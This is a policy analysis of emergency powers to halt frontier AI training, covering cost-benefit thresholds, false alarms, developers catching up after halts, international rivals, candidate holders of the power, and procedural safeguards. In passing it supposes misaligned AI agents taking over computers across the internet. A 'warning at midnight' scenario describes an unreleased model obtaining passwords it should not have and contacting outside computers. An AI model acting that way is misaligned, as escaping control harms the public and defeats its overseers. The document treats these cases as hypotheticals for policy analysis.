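With a cost of $1 billion, a harm of $100 billion and an *r* of one half, the bar is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. These numbers are invented but not absurd. Idling 100,000 chips for 135 days would alone cost about $900 million. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

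The FRONTIER Act would allow an order over a risk of little more than $1 billion in property damage. A $1 billion halt could never be worth its cost against that harm, because it would prevent only half the damage even if the harm were certain. A three-day order costing $33 million would be worth it if the probability were above about 7%. A catastrophe, however, might cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A $1 billion halt would then be worth its cost if the probability were above one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so almost any worrying report would meet that threshold, and the case for a halt would depend on whether it reduces the danger at all.

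### Right to halt, and usually wrong

Suppose one review in 500 concerns a real emergency, and the officials' test catches 90% of real emergencies but wrongly flags 2% of other cases. In 500 reviews, the test produces on average 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

After an alarm, the probability of a real emergency is therefore 8.3%, well above the 2% bar. Officials who followed the rule would order a halt after every alarm and be mistaken eleven times in twelve. On paper the rule would still be worthwhile, because the 11 halts would cost $11 billion and prevent an expected $45 billion of harm.

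The public, however, would mostly see mistaken halts. With 50 reviews a year, officials would halt a model about once a year, but only about one halt every 11 years would be justified. There is a 42% chance that their first ten orders would all be mistaken. Even a justified order might look mistaken afterwards, because the disaster it prevented never happened.

The simple rule leaves out any effect that one order has on the next. After several false alarms, developers may comply more slowly or move work abroad, so each halt would prevent less harm. In this example, halts are no longer worthwhile once *r* falls from 50% to below 12%.

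Congress could also repeal the power. At 50 reviews a year, the power is worth about $3.4 billion a year after its costs, or $68 billion over 20 years. If each false alarm raised the chance of repeal by five percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the gain from issuing an order. Nobody has measured how false alarms affect support for an AI halt power, so the true increase in the chance of repeal could be much smaller or larger.

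Officials could reduce unjustified long halts by issuing a three-day order after the first alarm and a long order only if a second test confirms the danger. If the second test also catches 90% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 10% of other cases, nearly half of the long orders would be justified. The total cost of halts would fall from about $11 billion to $2.2 billion per 500 reviews, although officials would miss 19% of real emergencies instead of 10%. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and whatever misleads one set of testers about a model may also mislead the next.

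### Catching up afterwards

New chips and outside research may let a halted developer recover some of the lost time. The economist Li Gan (2026) models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, the developer is in an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes that the developer's computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power makes research twice as fast.

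If this developer pauses for 12 months at the start, it finishes only 5.2 months late. By the same formula, a one-month halt delays the finish by about 11 days if it comes at the start and by 29 days if it comes a month before the end. The developer's ability to make up lost time weakens the complaint that an early halt sets a company back permanently, but it also means the halt gives the public less time than its length suggests. The result depends on chips continuing to arrive, and investors might pay for fewer of them after several halts.

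Fast catch-up could be dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that computing power left unused during an international pause could cause a very fast takeoff when the pause ends. Gan, by contrast, finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level of ability. But he assumes that each gain in ability is equally dangerous however fast it happens. This assumption is hard to accept if people have to test each new model, since faster progress leaves them less time to find its faults.

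### Whether developers use the time well

Gan values a month's pause as

*mA* − *w*

where *A* is the danger still ahead, *m* is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model in use for that month. At the start of the 18 months, *m* is about 8.6% and *w* is tiny, so pausing helps. Just before month 16 the value turns negative. The current model is by then dangerous to keep running, and little danger lies ahead for new safety knowledge to reduce.

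This seems to weaken the case for emergency halts, which officials would be most likely to order when AI systems were already dangerous. However, the pause in this model stops research and leaves the current AI system in use. An order that also stopped its use would remove most of *w*. Late in development, an order against training alone could therefore raise the risk where a broader order would lower it.

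The benefit also depends on what the company does with its chips. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause removes about 17% of later danger if the company moves its research chips to safety work, but only 4% if it uses them to serve customers. This choice can affect a lot of computing power. At one frontier laboratory, at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to accounts cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Officials could make safety work a condition of release, provided the order exempted that work.

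Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a rich source of evidence and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

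A halt order would normally last weeks or months. In Gan's scenario, halving the danger takes 2.9 months, about the length of one 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act, even if every chip is used for safety research. Bringing the final model below the scenario's limit on monthly risk takes at least 17 months. An order of a few weeks is better suited to closing a security hole than to correcting what a model has learned, unless researchers already know how to correct it.

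The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan tested this by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the 18 months, and pausing immediately was still best. Waiting was noticeably better only if half of the early safety knowledge also became useless for later models, and even then the best-timed pause left a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

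Gan's model assumes that pausing reduces risk, so these figures are not evidence that it does. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgments that the AI Futures Project made with a system of outside risk assessors in mind. The model is still useful for comparing kinds of pause.

### Rivals abroad and at home

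If the leading country halts, others can continue. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

In the simplest version of his formula, an 18-day halt closes about 10% of the gap in ability and a 135-day halt closes 56%, so the leader would still be ahead after either one. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, almost exactly as long as the longest halt the FRONTIER Act would allow without renewal. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from copying.

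A policy's effect on a country's lead is also different from its effect on safety. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone, with safety research continuing, cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause cuts it to 27%. Yet some milder domestic rules raise the global risk while lowering the leader's own. A monthly limit on risk does this because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up to a very capable model. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

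Long halts are riskier than short ones because paused countries keep accumulating chips. A follower that secretly resumed training would need 8.6 months to catch up after one year of a joint pause but only 5.7 months after two, so inspectors would have less time to find a violation. In Gan's main example, countries can sustain an agreement for 18.9 months before the necessary monitoring costs more than it is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. Gan had no evidence for the values he gave to survival and strategic control, so these time limits are only illustrations.

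The model treats each country as a single developer, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act would stop one company. Its domestic competitors could benefit within weeks, and customers might move to a model with the same fault. Suppose a halt prevents half the harm a model would have done, but extra use of a rival's model cancels four-fifths of that benefit. Then *r* is 10% instead of 50%, and the bar for a halt rises from 2% to 10%, so an 8.3% alarm would no longer justify the order. Officials should therefore check whether competing models have the same fault before halting one.

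### More careful or more secretive

The threat of a halt could make developers more careful, because those that prevent emergencies should receive fewer halt orders. But this incentive is weak when most alarms are false. In the earlier example, a company that halved its chance of a real emergency would reduce its expected number of orders by only 4%, while one that hid enough warning signs to avoid half of its reviews would reduce it by half. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless cases, halving the chance of a real emergency would reduce expected orders by about a third. Better tests would give companies more reason to invest in safety and would also reduce mistaken halts.

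More inspection would make concealment less attractive. In Gan's model of agreements, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter a country from secretly resuming development. If the country resumed anyway, it would still have a 68% chance of not being caught in time. These percentages depend on assumed payoffs for countries and do not apply to companies. But a regulator of companies could face the same problem, because inspections that make cheating unprofitable on average may still miss most of the companies that cheat anyway.

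There is little evidence from real companies. OpenAI publicly disclosed its pauses in August and September, when no dedicated halt power existed. Nobody knows whether it would have disclosed as much if doing so could have led to a longer, compulsory stop. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, which would reduce reliance on voluntary reports. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

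### The September 2026 dispute

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wanted the US government to develop tools for slowing AI if necessary. Amodei published his essay on the weekend of 12 September. Besides the evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He noted that companies would find some coordination legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

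President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the three executives had called for one. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explained that Trump saw AI as a contest with China and wanted minimal regulation. His allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

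Some people who favour regulation were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A coordinated slowdown could suit the leader because it might preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei wrote that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This possible commercial benefit is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

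On 29 September the White House and six AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

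The dispute was about the general speed of development, and neither side's position on speed determines its view of emergency halts. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation to limit the speed of development but described stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". The administration refused to slow the industry, but it had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June. The White House's argument about China is much stronger against a long national slowdown than against an 18-day order for one model.

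### What nobody has measured

Gan's conclusions depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has been able to test. The table gives four from his papers on risk ceilings and agreements.

| Unmeasured quantity | Main assumption | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later danger removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | None | Slowing development by limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points |
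| Early safety knowledge that still works on the strongest models | All of it | Half | A 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 44 points instead of 60 |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25%, one forecasting group's estimate | A month's pause removes about a fifth as much danger |
| When the danger ends | When the first country finishes | When each country has finished | A two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7% |

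The false-alarm rate is easier to measure. Officials could run their test on past cases that turned out to be harmless and count how many it flagged. In the example above, an alarm no longer justifies a $1 billion halt if the test flags more than about 9% of harmless cases. Officials could tell a 2% rate from a 9% rate with a few hundred cases, but they might need years to collect that many because so few companies build frontier models.

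## Who should hold the power

Who holds the power to halt training affects how many halts are mistaken and how many dangers go unanswered. Given the same evidence, an official who fears blame for a disaster may order a halt when one who fears a quarrel with the industry would not. Klaassen and Frazier think lawmakers have left questions open, including who would use a kill switch and what would justify it. These two questions are connected. A biased holder can do limited damage if the law allows a halt only on narrow grounds that a court can check, but much more depends on the holder's judgment if the grounds are as loose as the FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent risk.

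Polls give little guidance on who should hold the power. In the September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. An article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, promoting his own bill, cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to be able to shut their models down. That result doesn't show who voters think should order a shutdown.

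### Seven possible holders

The ratings below are judgments because, of these holders, only the Commerce Secretary is known to have forced a frontier model out of use.

| Holder | Speed | Technical knowledge | Independence from industry | Exposure to political misuse | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Hours | Depends on advisers | Low | High | Elections, and slow court review |
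| Commerce Secretary | Hours | Fairly good | Low to medium | High | The President, Congress and courts |
| Homeland Security Secretary | Hours | Weakened by staff cuts | Medium | High | The President, Congress and courts |
| Independent agency | Hours, once it has staff | Potentially the best | Medium | Lower, if its members are secure | Congress and courts |
| Federal court | Hours to months | Low | High | Low | Appeals and written reasons |
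| State governor | Hours | Low in most states | Varies | Medium to high | Voters in one state |
| International body | Probably weeks or more | Could be good | Could be high | Depends on its members | Weak |

A President can act quickly because nobody else has to agree, but may rely on advisers whom no statute mentions. The White House's more aggressive approach to AI this year came partly from the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. David Sacks helped delay the executive order on AI testing after he had left his White House post.

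The Commerce Secretary oversees the government's main AI testing centre and, under the FRONTIER Act, would license the verification organizations. But the Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, and the President can dismiss the Secretary at any time.

Homeland Security would start from a weaker position. By June its cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, the Brennan Center reported, and it had not had a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. Lieu, whose AI Kill Switch Act would give the department the power, now chairs the House Democratic caucus. He wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could therefore get the power before it has rebuilt the staff needed to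 use it.

The Brennan Center prefers an independent agency, at least for testing models and perhaps for licensing them. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI regulation and stress that a flexible agency has to be fast. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which enforces that Act, can order a reactor to shut down immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The first reactor did not restart for about two years, so an independent expert body can be willing to order a shutdown and still be slow to lift it. Such a body's independence depends on whether the President can remove its members, and Trump dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners in June 2025.

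A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An order issued that way normally lasts no more than 14 days. Federal judges have life tenure and little reason to please either the industry or the President. However, they cannot look for dangers on their own and have to learn the technical facts from the parties' experts. Courts are also not always quick. Florida filed its motion against OpenAI in a state court in September, and no ruling is publicly known.

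California's governor would have more practical influence than most governors, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But a halt in California would affect users across the country who can't vote in its elections. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. Many state legislatures took back some emergency authority from governors after the COVID-19 pandemic, so a governor might not be able to sustain a halt alone.

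Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, interviewed for TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power*, trusted neither governments nor industry groups with the role and wanted a new international authority. Another interviewee, the AI lawyer Demetrius Floudas, saw a realistic route in the Digital Cooperation Organisation, whose ministers agreed in February to begin work on a binding AI treaty. Neither the United States nor China belongs to it. Floudas compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA can inspect, report, and refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. It cannot shut down a country's reactor, so a similar AI body would be better at detecting danger than at halting it.

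National governments outside the United States have a different limitation. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline's objection is that a British switch would not stop systems built in America. It could still stop a British data centre, but not the developers most likely to cause an emergency.

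### Punishing enemies and sparing friends

People who fear political misuse can point to how the Trump administration treated Anthropic before the June order. The company had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, TechRound reported. When the government later submitted the record behind its decision, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called it "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

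None of this stopped Anthropic from training models. But both House bills would give the power to halt training to a Secretary whom the same President could dismiss.

The evidence of a political motive for the June order is weaker. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, according to Rozenshtein. But supporters of the administration denied any link to the earlier dispute, and Amazon's warning gave officials another reason to act. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the order "baffling". The administration had cut off close allies from the models while loosening limits on chip sales to China, an inconsistency that haste could explain as well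 as malice.

Even a well-meant order can look like punishment. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* complained that the government had singled out a developer that had loudly publicised its model's hacking abilities. Other companies might conclude that it is safer to disclose less about what their models can do.

Some critics of the June order still want a federal power. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but by clear rules and without favouring any company. In July the group endorsed Lieu's bill, and MacKenzie called it a commonsense safeguard in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill gives the power to a political appointee, so ARI seems to care more about the rules than about who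 holds the power. ARI may be too trusting, because an appointee can apply a clear rule to one company and overlook the same behaviour at another.

The opposite fear is that whoever holds the power will do too little. The Brennan Center warned that Sacks and other people close to Trump could intervene when regulators made demands the industry disliked, and that some developers had donated to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. Experts can also become too close to the companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that a good government evaluator has to hire from frontier laboratories because few other people have the skills. Some of those hires will expect to return to the laboratories. If the companies also help design the tests, they help decide what counts as dangerous.

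An official could halt training at a company the President dislikes and also ignore a warning about a donor's model. Independence from industry would help prevent only the second mistake, while independence from the President would help prevent both. That is the strongest reason to prefer an agency or a court over a Cabinet secretary.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

On 10 June, two days before the government blocked two of Anthropic's models, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. After receiving the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic repeated that the government should have this ability, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block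 dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to protect its lead. The accusation is plausible, since a large company can pay for compliance more easily than a small one, but the proposal would also have exposed Anthropic's best products to a ban.

In its detailed framework, Anthropic (2026) sets out a menu of options for lawmakers. An agency would review reports from the developer and from an independent evaluator, and could act on four kinds of violation:

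- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to sue for any remedy instead of imposing one itself.

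Barring the agency from acting on its own assessment would stop a vindictive official from inventing a danger, but it would also stop a competent official from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed. The first three violations concern procedure, so the agency could ask a court to block a company's next model over a late report, without evidence that the model was dangerous. A fine would usually be a better response.

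OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June, would give the government much less power. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release, but could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI wanted civilian scientists to do this work, whereas the White House had put the NSA in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The NSA probably knows more about hacking, but it keeps much of its evidence secret. It also exploits software flaws, so it may want early access to a model for reasons other than public safety.

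Khan's main criticism is that OpenAI's plan contains no hard stop. A company that ignored a warning would have to disclose it and could be liable for severe harm later, but liability does not undo a catastrophe. Release would also be automatic if the evaluator missed its deadline, so the evaluator would have the least influence when it was most overloaded. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. She grants that OpenAI's design has the advantage of preventing any single official from acting as a censor.

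That advantage would be smaller in practice, because officials who could only recommend would still have export controls, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration in June. If Congress provides no proper emergency power, officials who believe they face an emergency will probably misuse another power.

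### Verifiers who can only refer

A verification organization under the FRONTIER Act can report a danger but can't order a halt. This division helps both sides, because the auditors can report a danger without having to decide whether it justifies idling thousands of chips, and the Secretary has to consider evidence from people who were not looking for a reason to punish the company.

The division works badly if officials can act only after a referral. Suppose, with invented figures, that auditors notice 80% of real dangers and officials act on 90% of the dangers they know about. If officials must wait for a referral, 72% of real dangers lead to an order. If they may also act alone, and their own testers find half of what the auditors miss, the share rises to 81%. Giving officials more ways to learn of dangers will generally mean fewer missed dangers but more false alarms. The FRONTIER Act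 lets officials act without a referral, while the strictest version of Anthropic's plan requires one.

Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays have a reason not to report problems. Anthropic suggests paying them from a common fund and assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. That would remove the payment problem, but the testers would need to work for someone other than the Secretary who issues the orders. Otherwise, the separation between detecting problems and deciding how to respond would largely disappear.

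### A warning at midnight

Suppose an auditor finds signs at midnight that an unreleased model, which its developer already uses internally, has obtained passwords it shouldn't have and is contacting outside computers. The auditor thinks the danger is real but can't rule out a mislabelled test. The developer's night staff want to wait until morning.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor calls the Commerce Department, which wakes the Secretary, who serves a provisional order without notice at 2 a.m.

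Now suppose a court holds the power, and an agency has to ask it for the order. The agency's lawyers take a sworn statement from the auditor, write an application and find the judge on duty, who signs a restraining order at 5 a.m.

If the model is escaping, those three hours could be decisive. But if engineers prove by morning that the apparent escape was a test, the developer can ask the Secretary to rescind the order, and a Secretary reluctant to admit a mistake can take 14 days to answer. In court, the developer can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, and might succeed by day 5.

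Whether the Secretary or the court should hold the power depends on the size of the danger. Suppose an order idles 100,000 chips at $6.6 million a day, so the nine extra days a false alarm lasts under the Secretary cost $59 million. Suppose also that one alarm in twelve is real, as in the earlier example, and that each hour of delay in a real emergency adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The Secretary's speed is then worth the longer false alarms only if the disaster would cost more than about $22 billion. For a danger near the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in damage, the court would be the better choice.

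Congress could combine the two by letting the Secretary issue the order at 2 a.m. and having it expire after 72 hours unless a judge upheld it. Anthropic's framework includes a similar option. The government would lose no time in a real emergency, and the judge would have time to hear from experts. If the judge rejected the order as a false alarm, the halt would have lasted at most three days and cost about $20 million. The law would have to prevent the Secretary from issuing a new order on the same facts.

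### Testing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Halts based on rumour or spite | Missed dangers, if writing takes too long |
| A second official's agreement | Mistaken halts | Missed dangers, if the second official is absent or timid |
| Automatic lapse | Mistaken halts that drag on | Missed dangers, if the problem outlasts the order |
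| Notice to the legislature | Some politically motivated halts | Missed dangers, if officials fear a hostile hearing |
| Fast court review | Mistaken halts that drag on | Missed dangers, if the judge misunderstands the evidence |
| Compensation | Careless halts | Missed dangers, if officials fear the bill |

Written findings take little time if the law allows a short one at first. The finding should also explain why comparable models from other companies may stay in use. Anthropic proposes holding models of equal capability to the same standard, and a written comparison would help a court detect favouritism. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June why it restricted Fable and not GPT-5.5.

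The AI Kill Switch Act would make the Homeland Security Secretary consult two other officials, but neither could prevent an order. Requiring one of them to agree would stop more mistakes. It would do little against a President who wanted to punish a company, since the President could dismiss both. A testing agency head who serves a fixed term would be a better second signatory. To avoid an overnight delay, an order could take effect with one signature and expire after 24 hours unless the second official also signs.

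Notice to Congress is probably the weakest of the six. The National Emergencies Act requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. According to AlterNet's *Expert* (2018), the legal scholar Elizabeth Goitein said that they had not done so once in more than 40 years. Requiring a vote to keep a long halt in force would be much stronger, but a divided Congress might then end a justified halt by failing to vote.

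Compensation for a mistaken halt gives officials little reason to be more careful unless the money comes from their own budget. Payment from general government funds would still help the company. Companies might also report incidents more readily if they knew they would be compensated for a mistaken halt, so the government would miss fewer dangers. The law should exclude companies whose own violations caused the alarm.

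If orders lapse automatically and are reviewed quickly, a timid official may also be more willing to act, because a mistake will not last long. Still, all six safeguards mainly restrain an official who wants to order a halt, and none forces a reluctant official to respond to a warning. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consider an order after a referral, but sets no deadline for the decision.

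Congress could require a written answer within 24 hours, with a copy to an inspector general or a congressional committee. An official who refused to act would then leave a record that investigators could find after a disaster. That would reduce missed dangers, but some officials would order a halt just to protect themselves.
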